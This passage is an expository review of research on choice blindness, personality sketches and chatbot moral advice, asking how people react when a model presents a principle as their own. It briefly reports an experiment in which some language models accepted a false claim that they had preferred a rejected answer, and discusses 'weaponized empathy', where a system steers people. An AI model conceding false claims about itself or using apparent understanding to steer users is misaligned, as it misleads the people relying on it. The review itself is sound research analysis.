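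More recent experiments suggest that many people notice swaps without reporting them. For *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers in Tübingen, Germany, had people choose between pictures on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs and objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, people picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. In both experiments, people's pupils widened at swaps they didn't report.

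These results cast doubt on the word "blindness", but they don't settle what happened in Lund. In the Tübingen study, a computer swapped eight of the sixteen choices each person had to explain, so people had many chances to notice. The Tübingen researchers accept that people may have different reasons for staying silent after a magic trick with paper, such as doubting their own memory.

Whether people report a swap also depends on how competent the experimenter seems. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that used the task with faces. In the first, a fake Windows error interrupted the session, and an actor posing as a researcher fixed it either confidently or with obvious difficulty. Of the people who had met the struggling researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those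 who had met the confident one. The difference had faded by the last swap. In the other two experiments, one of them online with 442 people, the cue of incompetence came before the task began and had an effect only at the first swap. In both, people who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened, so they may have become more willing to complain rather than better at noticing.

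### Do the new opinions last?

If people were only being polite, the reversed opinion should disappear once the conversation is over. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) with 140 people, then repeated the experiment with 232. Participants rated policies, such as returning Swedish schools to state control, on a tablet, which then moved two of their ratings to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the policies again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

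People accepted about half of the altered answers, much as in the park. A week later, their views on those policies were still closer to the altered answer, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale if they had only confirmed it and about 20 if they had explained it. Politeness can't easily explain this. Careless rating doesn't explain it either, since only 12% to 17% of unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint by then, compared with 41% to 47% of accepted altered answers.

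But people chose which answers to correct, and presumably left the ones they cared less about. Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones is safer, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. By that comparison, answers shifted by about 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and only about 5 to 7 after a week.

The extra effect of explaining is less certain for the same reason. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, so the alterations they accepted may have been to answers they held weakly. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, they found no reliable difference between explaining and confirming. But they also found that a person's initial confidence in an answer hardly predicted how far it would shift, which reduces this concern.

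Studies have had mixed results on whether altering people's answers changes how they intend to vote. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on divisive issues to place them in the opposite political camp. People detected no more than 22% of the changes, and the team found a change in how they intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the same method in Argentina and found no such change. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not objected, which fits the Tübingen finding.

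In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that presenting people with false, moderate answers as their own could make them see themselves, at least temporarily, as more open to competing candidates. The researchers had described these answers favorably, as open-minded, and thought people might have reacted differently if told they were "wishy-washy." So people may be more willing to accept an answer as their own when it flatters them.

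The method has also worked on religious belief. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which many people endorsed and justified reversals of their answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. Their religious attitudes then moved towards the false answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Religious participants noticed the reversals at least as often as atheists did.

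None of these results shows that people must believe the altered answer is theirs. The best test of this is in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, in which Olson, Artenie and colleagues asked 145 students about avoiding unpleasant experiences even when these might be useful. One group explained their real answers. A second explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80% of this group did not notice. A third explained similarly altered answers but knew they were hypothetical.

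A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers agreed less with the statements in question, and the researchers found no large difference between the two. They suggest that one mechanism depends on believing the answer is one's own, while another comes from explaining an answer, whoever gave it. With only about 50 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of self-attribution. The third group may also have guessed which way the researchers hoped they would change. Still, this study comes closest to making the comparison missing from the Lund survey, and its results suggest a smaller role for self-attribution than Hall and colleagues proposed.

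### Swapped preferences between chatbot answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped chatbot answers, the same material from which Inverse Constitutional AI and GCAI derive principles. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." They did not report 91% of these swaps.

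One person had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate". An extracting model that relied on this explanation would summarize reasons for a choice the person had not made.

Wu found that nine participants who had never objected to a swap described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that this makes no difference to the data, because the system records the same label whether a person missed the swap or ignored it. The same is true of a presenter who records only whether Ruth says yes.

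Wu also told fifteen language models, calmly, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only their choice remained, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still objected to nearly every false claim. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that showing people their original judgments and reasons beside the principle would be an easy precaution for them too.

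### A sentence Ruth has never seen

An induced principle is new to the person, so they have no earlier answer to remember. People in the park had rated the original sentence minutes before and still failed to correct about half the reversals. Ruth has only her four judgments to check a principle against, and more than one principle fits them. We therefore can't use the 47.2% correction rate to estimate how often people would reject an induced principle that misrepresents them.

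Self-attribution should also be weaker for Ruth than for the Lund participants, who saw their own marks on the page, strong evidence of what they had said. Ruth has only a presenter's inference, "You believe that", and she knows she has never said the sentence. The presenter is also usually not lying to her. A faithful summary may put into words something she already thought, in which case her quick yes is correct.

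This makes mistakes harder to count than in the Lund survey, where the researchers knew the original answer. One solution would be to take two principles that fit a person's judgments equally well and pick one at random. Half the participants would see it described as "what you believe", and the rest would see it without attribution. Any extra agreement in the first group would come from the attribution.

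The request for an explanation may carry over more directly to chatbots. A chatbot might tell Ruth that she believes people should hear the truth about important matters, and then ask why she cares about this. She would be giving reasons for the principle before anyone had asked whether she agreed with it. The students in Olson and Artenie's third group changed their answers even though they knew the altered ones were not theirs, so telling Ruth that a model wrote the sentence might not stop it from influencing her. It would be fairer to ask her first what is wrong with the sentence.

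## Descriptions labelled "for you": personality sketches and AI portraits of values

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people respond to descriptions of themselves, using personality sketches rather than moral principles. Some of their experiments include the comparison missing from the Lund survey, in which one group reads a text with the claim that it describes them and another group reads the same text without that claim.

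### Thirty-nine identical sketches

Bertram Forer, a clinical psychologist in Los Angeles, told his introductory class about a test he had devised, and the students asked to take it. The test listed hobbies, reading materials, job duties and secret hopes. A week later he gave each of the 39 students a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. The sketches were all the same, and Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book (*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer, 1949).

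The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of about 4.3. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed with "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The student who gave the sketch a 2 had accepted just five statements but rated the test itself a 4.

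Psychologists later called this the *Barnum effect*, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to have a little something for everybody. It means accepting a vague description that fits most people as a good description of oneself. Forer was less interested in whether his students were foolish than in how clinicians sometimes checked a test by asking clients whether its results sounded right, which he called "personal validation". If a description fits nearly everyone, the client's agreement is no evidence that the test works.

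An extracting model could easily write a principle of this kind. "You value honesty, but you know that kindness sometimes has to come first" fits all four of Ruth's judgments, but it also fits most other people's and doesn't settle the case of the man with dementia. Suppose 98% of people would accept it if a model had drawn it from their own judgments, and 95% if the model had drawn it from a stranger's. Ruth would then be only 1.03 times as likely (98 ÷ 95) to accept the principle if it came from her judgments as she would if it came from a stranger's. If the figures for a more definite principle were 80% and 40%, she would be twice as likely to accept it if it came from her own judgments, even though fewer people would accept that principle overall.

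### The same text with another label

All of Forer's students believed the sketch was about them in particular, so his demonstration can't show whether that belief mattered. C. R. Snyder and G. R. Larson tested this in 1972. They gave people the same general sketch, but told one group that it was written specifically for them and another that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it a more accurate description of themselves.

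*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) lists six later publications that found the same thing, four of them by Snyder and his collaborators. In one, from 1974, three groups of 26 to 28 people were told that their sketch came from an interview, a standard personality test or a projective test, respectively. In a projective test, people interpret something ambiguous, such as an inkblot. Another group was told that the sketch was generally true of people. The three "for you" groups gave average ratings between 4.22 and 4.54. Two other teams found no significant effect of the label, though most of their results were in the same direction. The review doesn't give the averages for the general label, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

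This is good evidence that attribution alone can raise acceptance, since the rated words were identical. But "for you" implied that somebody had examined the person's test and found support for the sketch. If a psychologist really had done so, that would be a reason to trust it. Some people may also have hesitated to criticize work done on their behalf. A presenter who tells Ruth that a principle comes from her own answers gives her the same reasons to trust it and to be polite about it.

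### Vagueness, flattery and prestige

People accept vague statements about themselves partly because the statements are true. Most people, for example, are sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Dickson and Kelly therefore object to calling the participants gullible, and note that people can usually tell true from false when the feedback is specific. People also notice that a description is trivial when asked about it. In a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene, students rated a Barnum sketch as more accurate than their real test results but less individual. Without that prompt, people tend to rate "their" sketch as truer of themselves than of others.

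People also accepted favorable personality sketches more readily than unfavorable ones in nearly every study that compared them. The reason is less clear, because making a kind statement unkind usually changes how many people it is true of.

The prestige of the source made surprisingly little difference. Each row below compares two supposed sources, and the ratings ran up to 5.

| More respectable source | Average rating | Less respectable source | Average rating |
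|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychologist | 4.6 (20 people) | Graduate student | 4.6 (20 people) |
| Professional psychologist | 4.38 (57 people) | Inexperienced student | 4.05 (79 people) |
| Valid personality test | 4.06 (16 people) | Satirical test | 3.84 (13 people) |
| Handwriting analysis | 3.52 (64 people) | Horoscope | 3.44 (64 people) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though a modest effect could have gone undetected in groups this small. The two averages in the second row come from separate experiments. The last row is from *Acceptance of general personality interpretations* (Snyder, Larsen and Bloom, 1976), which also found no difference between those two sources and a psychological test. It also didn't matter whether a sketch was a computer printout or handwritten.

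The one exception was that people accepted *unfavorable* sketches more readily from someone of high status. So prestige may matter little when a presenter tells Ruth that she values honesty, but more when the presenter attributes to her a principle she would rather not hold, such as "You think it is fine to deceive people who can't find out."

### Telling children that they are tidy

A description can also change how people see themselves. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly cite, people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and love of change. Those who read the "high" version then rated themselves higher on a personality questionnaire. It isn't clear whether they behaved differently.

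Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen measured behavior in a study of Chicago schoolchildren published in 1975. For several days, adults at the school told one class of fifth-graders that they *were* neat and tidy, and told another class that they *should be* neat and tidy and explained why. A third class heard neither message. The children in the first class became the best at putting litter in the bin, and were still the best at a follow-up. In a second study, telling younger children that they were good at arithmetic, or were working hard at it, improved their scores more than telling them that they ought to be.

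Telling someone that they hold a value is a factual claim, which may be false, while urging them to adopt it usually implies that they don't hold it yet. Miller and his colleagues thought that this difference explained their result. "You should be tidy" insultingly suggests that you are messy and is obviously an attempt to change you, but "You are tidy" is pleasant to hear and doesn't sound like persuasion.

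Each message in the litter study went to a whole class, so the classes may have differed in other ways. The study also measured the children's conduct without asking whether they agreed that people should be tidy. Still, it suggests why attributing a principle to Ruth might work better than recommending it. If a presenter says that she *should* tell people the truth about important matters, she will probably ask why, but if the presenter says that she already believes this, she is more likely to search her memory for times when she acted on it, and she will find some.

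An attribution can also be hard to check afterwards. The children in the study who were told they were tidy became tidier, so the statement was truer by the end than when the adults first made it.

### An AI portrait of twenty people

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied what happens when a language model describes a person's values. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day, built on Claude Sonnet 4, about their jobs, friends and hobbies. They each sent it an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. They also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that scores people on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature. The researchers then interviewed each person at length about what the AI had inferred, using a set of exercises they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

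In one exercise, participants read four answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. A model wrote all four in the first person, basing one on the participant's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, one on values opposite to theirs and one on random values. Participants didn't know which was which, and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On questions they had written themselves, the average ratings were 4.83 for answers based on chats, 4.62 for the questionnaire, 3.70 for random values and 2.27 for opposite values. Some people gave the random answers middling scores because the answers were nice, or general enough to cover any kind of value, which is another example of the Barnum effect.

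The model also predicted each person's answers to the values questionnaire. Its predictions were within one point of the person's answer 63.6% of the time, but two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time. Participants then saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's predictions. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers, and five preferred the model's.

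These five can't have been deferring to the AI, because they didn't know which chart it had made and hadn't yet read its reasons for the scores. Some had plausible explanations. One realized she had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of a scale, and that the AI had been more opinionated on her behalf. A third thought the AI did best on the questions where his own answer had been "it depends".

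After choosing, participants read the model's reasons for all 57 of its answers. They were most impressed when it connected things they had thought unrelated. It inferred one man's concern for national stability from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school, and rated that concern a 5, as he had. They resisted when the evidence was silly, such as a cheap kebab taken as a sign that somebody didn't care about wealth. They also objected to exaggeration. One woman had written that she was embarrassed to exist, and the model inferred that she cared intensely about never being shamed, but she said she didn't really care what others thought of her. Several pointed out that Day had information about only part of their lives.

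In the most worrying case, a man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. On reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." His silence was very weak evidence, since most people don't discuss national security with a friendly chatbot. Yun and colleagues call his reaction automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output. They may be right, though he could also have noticed something true about himself. In a later essay, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), they add that several participants noticed this bias in themselves as it happened.

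By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues conclude by warning about "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to steer them or extract information. They argue that people have evolved ways of spotting each other's ulterior motives, and that these fail against text from a system whose aims nobody can inspect. The study didn't test this, since Day had no such hidden agenda, and people have always been able to deceive one another by letter. But the man who revised his view of national security did so even though nobody was trying to persuade him, and a company with something to sell could write much more persuasive reasons.

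The study did not control for attribution. The model wrote its reasons in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, which attributes them to the participant more strongly than "you believe that" does. No group read the same reasons as a description of somebody else, or of young people in general, so we can't tell how much of their appeal came from being presented as the participant's own.

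### Perhaps the portrait was accurate

However, people may accept a description because it is correct. Day's users had written thousands of words about themselves, whereas Forer ignored his students' answers. The blind ratings support this explanation, because answers based on a person's chats clearly beat the random ones when neither was labelled.

High ratings alone can't establish that a description is accurate. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), people rated their personality profiles from a chatbot and from a questionnaire at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Both profiles may well have been accurate, but Forer's students gave a slightly higher average rating to a page of text from astrology. Researchers can test whether a description fits the person it was written for by giving some people a sham description or one that belongs to someone else. Testing an induced principle this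 way would need four groups.

| | "This comes from your answers" | No attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Principle drawn from the person's own judgments | Accuracy and label | Accuracy only |
| Principle drawn from a stranger's judgments | Label only | Neither |

Comparing the two rows shows how much accuracy matters, and comparing the two columns shows how much the label matters. The apparent effect of accuracy depends on which stranger is chosen. In the VAPT study, the chat-based answers scored 1.13 points higher than the random ones and 2.56 points higher than the opposite ones, so a researcher who used only opposites would overestimate the model's accuracy. A stranger who agrees with Ruth about nearly everything would make the model look useless.

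Ruth might also read a stranger's principle and decide that it is right. If she then says that it describes her, she is mistaken about what she used to believe, but her moral judgment may be perfectly good. Personality sketches don't raise this problem, because reading that she is an extrovert can't make her one. Researchers should ask her separately whether she held the principle before and whether she agrees with it now.

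*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) used parts of this design with AI. A model used 20 office workers' messages and meeting transcripts to profile how each of them communicates. The workers compared replies based on that profile with replies based on their self-ratings and with generic replies, without knowing which was which. Overall they preferred the replies based on the profile, which again suggests that the profiles were accurate, although these replies also drew on snippets of the person's past conversations. The model tended to overrate people on desirable traits, which is the kind of error people find easiest to accept. Some workers changed their self-ratings after seeing the model's evidence, so any agreement measured after that would exaggerate the model's accuracy.

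The largest sham experiment here is *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In it, 238 people filled in fake astrology and personality assessments, played an investment game, and then received made-up predictions about how they would invest. Each person rated predictions supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Half the participants got flattering predictions and half got unflattering ones.

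A typical participant rated the validity of flattering AI predictions at an estimated 5.10 on a seven-point scale. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, and personality psychology scored about the same. People rated the predictions as slightly more personalized than valid, although nothing in them was personal. Participants who did better on tests of analytical thinking were no more skeptical.

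So a sham description from an AI can be convincing, and flattery affects how convincing it is much as it did with the old paper sketches. But Lee and colleagues, like Forer, told everyone that the predictions were personal. To make Snyder and Larson's comparison, they would have needed another group who were told that the same predictions were a forecast about investors in general.

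## The presenter's authority: moral advice from ChatGPT and from human advisers

In the experiments on personality sketches, it made little difference whether a sketch came from a psychologist or a student. The source might matter more for moral advice, because an adviser who tells people what is right claims to know something they may not. A writer who introduces a principle with "Ethicists hold that" implies that ethicists have such knowledge. Most research on such claims is about advice on particular cases, and much of it compares human advisers with chatbots.

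### The stranger on the bridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers then showed these answers to people facing a dilemma of this kind, 767 of them according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the German research institute bidt. People's judgments tended to follow whichever answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said that it had not influenced them, according to a press release on the science-news site Scimex, *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*

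ChatGPT had argued for every recommendation, so its arguments might have explained its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), the same team tested this with 1,269 people. Participants judged a version of Push, with a runaway trolley and a stranger on a bridge, after reading a question and an answer that recommended for or against pushing. Some answers included several sentences of argument, and others gave only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the answer either to ChatGPT, described as a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human", or to an unnamed moral adviser.

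| Source | Argument included | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Between 70% and 78% of people advised to push the stranger followed the advice, as did 73% to 82% of those advised not to. Everybody received some advice, so the experiment can't show how much each recommendation changed people's judgments. But most people in other studies reject pushing the stranger, so the advice to push probably had more effect.

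Neither removing the argument nor changing the source made a significant difference. The result about arguments looks solid, since bare recommendations did at least as well as reasoned ones for both sources. The result about sources is less certain, because Krügel and colleagues compared the groups separately for each direction of advice. Subtracting the last column from the one before it shows that reasoned advice made a difference of 57 percentage points when it came from the moral adviser and 43 when it came from ChatGPT. Without reasons, the differences were 59 and 54 points, and in the 2023 experiment they were 55 and 38. The moral adviser had the larger effect each time, so that label probably does make advice slightly more influential, although ChatGPT's advice also had a large effect.

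### Why a bare recommendation can work

Krügel and colleagues think people follow advice because moral dilemmas are unpleasant. Both options are bad, and any recommendation offers a way out. People then want to justify having followed it, and they can do this by seeing either the adviser as an authority or the advice as plausible.

Their evidence comes from ratings, on scales from 0 to 6, that participants gave after making their judgments. Among people who followed reasoned advice, the average rating for moral authority was 2.79 for ChatGPT and 3.19 for the moral adviser, while the average for plausibility was 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the adviser. The pattern was the same for advice without reasons. But the two sources gave identical advice, so ChatGPT's could not have actually been more plausible. Krügel and colleagues infer that people who couldn't credit the chatbot with authority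 compensated by finding its advice more plausible.

These averages leave out everyone who rejected the advice, so there is another possible explanation. If people demand more of a chatbot than of a human adviser before following its advice, those who do follow it will tend to be people who found the advice especially plausible from the start, and they may not have rationalized anything. Among all participants, ChatGPT's lead in plausibility was much smaller, at 3.95 to 3.76 with an argument and 3.29 to 3.12 without one. Asking people how plausible the advice was before they made their own judgment would be a better test.

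People might also defer to an adviser, treating the recommendation itself as a reason. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish this from weighing the adviser's reasons for oneself. They used everyday dilemmas rather than trolley problems. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover that you could get $300 online.

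In their first study, 189 people in Britain read advice that GPT-4o had written, favoring either the selfish or the generous option. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People rated Shields more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), but the advice influenced their judgments about equally under either name.

In the second study, 490 people gave their view of a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave sensible answers to some of them and nonsense to others. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. AdviceAI then gave everyone competent advice about the original dilemma. People who had seen the nonsense trusted it much less than the others did, but its advice changed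 their judgments by about as much.

In the third study, AdviceAI told 663 people to choose the selfish option, but its reasons varied. It gave some people good reasons, only restated the situation to others, and gave the rest absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. Restating the situation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. The published averages imply that good reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. Absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer one answer at a time, and do so as long as the answer seems good enough.

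This makes relief from a painful choice a less convincing general explanation, since few people agonize over selling a laptop. But the evidence doesn't establish deference either. It is obvious that $300 is more than $200 and that five lives are more than one, so a bare recommendation may prompt people to think of the reason and weigh it for themselves. Researchers could test this with recommendations whose reasons are hard to guess. If those worked just as well without an explanation, deference would be much more likely.

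These experiments asked people to judge cases, not to agree with a general principle. An induced principle usually comes without an argument, as the bare recommendations did, and the results suggest that the lack of an argument alone won't put people off. But when a presenter shows Ruth a sentence about honesty, she has no dilemma to resolve. She can say she isn't sure, so she may find it easier to resist the presenter's influence.

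### Trusting an adviser and following one

People often rate an AI's moral writing highly when they don't know who wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable above those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the style of the writing.

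In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Scientific American reported, when the study was still a preprint, that 900 evaluators rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the advice covered 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on everything except nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such tests because the column's problems are so difficult. On a hard problem, readers' preference for one answer is weak evidence that it is right.

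Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from the same column to test how knowing the source affects people's preferences. One group read only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read correctly labeled advice from GPT-4 and Appiah, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the advice without names and chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

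The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret, because the first group said whom they would rather ask and the second said which advice was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the label lowered the AI's share by about 7 points. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), by contrast, reports that people rated the overall quality of AI-written financial advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label.

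Distrust of AI advisers is clearer in Myers and Everett (2025), *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, which describes four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, participants read about cases such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group in hiding. They trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. They also distrusted both AI and human advisers who recommended killing one person as a means of saving others. Advisers who appealed to the greater good remained less trusted even after Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice.

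How people judge an AI adviser also depends on the situation. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency in high-stakes cases, particularly when it recommended the utilitarian option. This is consistent with Myers and Everett, since people can regard an adviser as a capable moral agent and still not trust it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI above humans when its job was only to uphold rules that others had already made, because it seemed to have no ulterior motives. An extracting model might give the same impression by saying "I have only summarized your own answers," even though it chose which summary to write.

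Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people to guess whether a person or a model had written each of a set of moral judgments. Participants agreed less with the judgments they thought were a model's, whoever had written them. Yet in dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. Garcia and colleagues describe the lower agreement with supposed model judgments as a bias against AI, but participants guessed the source themselves, so some may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it.

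These findings conflict mostly because the researchers measured different things. Dillion, Aharoni and Meincke and their colleagues asked how good the advice seemed. Myers and Everett asked how far people trusted the adviser, and Garcia and colleagues asked whether people agreed with a judgment. Only Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues tested whether advice influenced people's own judgments, and they found that people followed advisers they didn't especially trust. So even if Ruth says she has little faith in chatbots, a chatbot's opinion of a principle may still affect her answer.

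### Sharing a person's values but not the conclusion

People can agree with an adviser's reasons and reject the recommendation, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and used the scores to work out which option each person's values favored in eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

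Each participant then compared three chatbots. For somebody who put caring for others above achievement, the first recommended going to the party because being there shows Maya that you care, and the second recommended going because it would strengthen your reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for Maya includes not overextending yourself. When asked which they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%.

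Sharing a person's values gave a chatbot no clear advantage when the recommendation stayed the same. The first two chatbots gave the same recommendation for different reasons, and people chose them about equally often. This result doesn't clearly support Park and colleagues' suggestion that people may want an alternative view that starts from their own values. People preferred the third chatbot to the first, and those two differed only in that they recommended opposite options.

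But the advice may not have been the opposite of what participants would have done. The researchers inferred the favored option from general questions about values and didn't ask people what they would choose. A person who cares a lot about friends may still skip a party before a big presentation, and some participants may have picked the chatbot they agreed with. An extracting model could make a similar mistake if it infers someone's verdicts from a general value.

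The preference also disappeared when participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks. They more often declined to use any of them as the chatbot's role grew, from 12% of cases when it would only give advice to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

### What other people think

A presenter without credentials can still introduce a principle with "Most people agree that". The phrase gives no reason for the principle, but Ruth learns something from it about other people's opinions. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested the effect of this kind of information on 2,159 people. They took 135 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Participants gave a verdict on two disputes and said how confident they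 were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how many on each side had sounded certain, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then answered again.

In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the person changed their verdict or became less confident. The figure was 15.9% for people who saw how opinion divided, 10.6% for those who saw how certain each side was, and 12.1% for those who saw both. Among people who saw only the division of opinion, 27.3% of judgments weakened when most Reddit users disagreed with them, compared with 7.9% when most agreed. Confidence also rose more often with the same information, in 25.9% of the judgments where it could still rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

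Other people's certainty also mattered. When participants saw both kinds of information, their judgments weakened less often if people on their own side sounded certain, but certainty on the other side no longer had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a correct minority hold out against the majority, but could equally protect a mistaken minority from correction.

These effects are much smaller than the differences in the bridge dilemma. One likely reason is that participants had already committed to a verdict, whereas Krügel and colleagues' participants read the advice before answering. Landes and colleagues' later studies show that advice can change the minds of people who have already answered, but a presenter who asks for their answers before advising them can at least see the change.

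People who change their minds in this way may not be making a mistake. If a hundred people have thought about a dispute separately and ninety disagree with me, I may well have overlooked something. The inference is weaker when they have read one another's comments, as people on a forum can, because the ninety may then be repeating a single mistake. Most moral questions also have no agreed answer to check the majority against.

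### Should Ruth defer?

People often defer to experts about facts, and reasonably so. Most of us believe there are more than four phases of matter because physicists say so. Deferring about morality seems stranger. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who believes eating meat is wrong solely because an ethics professor said it was. Even if the professor is right, this person doesn't understand why, and will have trouble applying the belief to a new case such as eating oysters. Other philosophers object that a view adopted this way isn't authentically one's own.

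But some moral deference seems sensible. Suppose Ruth has to sit with the man with dementia this evening, and an experienced nurse tells her not to keep repeating that his wife is dead. If Ruth insisted on working it out for herself, the man would suffer from any mistakes she made while learning. She can also give the nurse's opinion a lot of weight without letting it settle the question, and think the question through when she has time.

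Ethicists have a weaker claim than the nurse to this sort of deference. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as anyone else's. Ethicists also disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned to give medical advice from an ethicist's judgments about cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it could approximate one ethicist's advice. Other medical ethicists might reject that advice, the principles behind it or the whole framework. A presenter who says "Ethicists hold that" should be ready to say which ethicists, and who disagrees with them.

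All this concerns whether a principle is *right*. Whether Ruth *holds* it is a separate question, which a presenter can't answer through expertise in ethics. Appiah could probably list many objections to a principle about honesty, but he doesn't know what Ruth thinks about diagnoses and surprise parties. To speak with authority about her principles, a presenter would need to know a lot about her.

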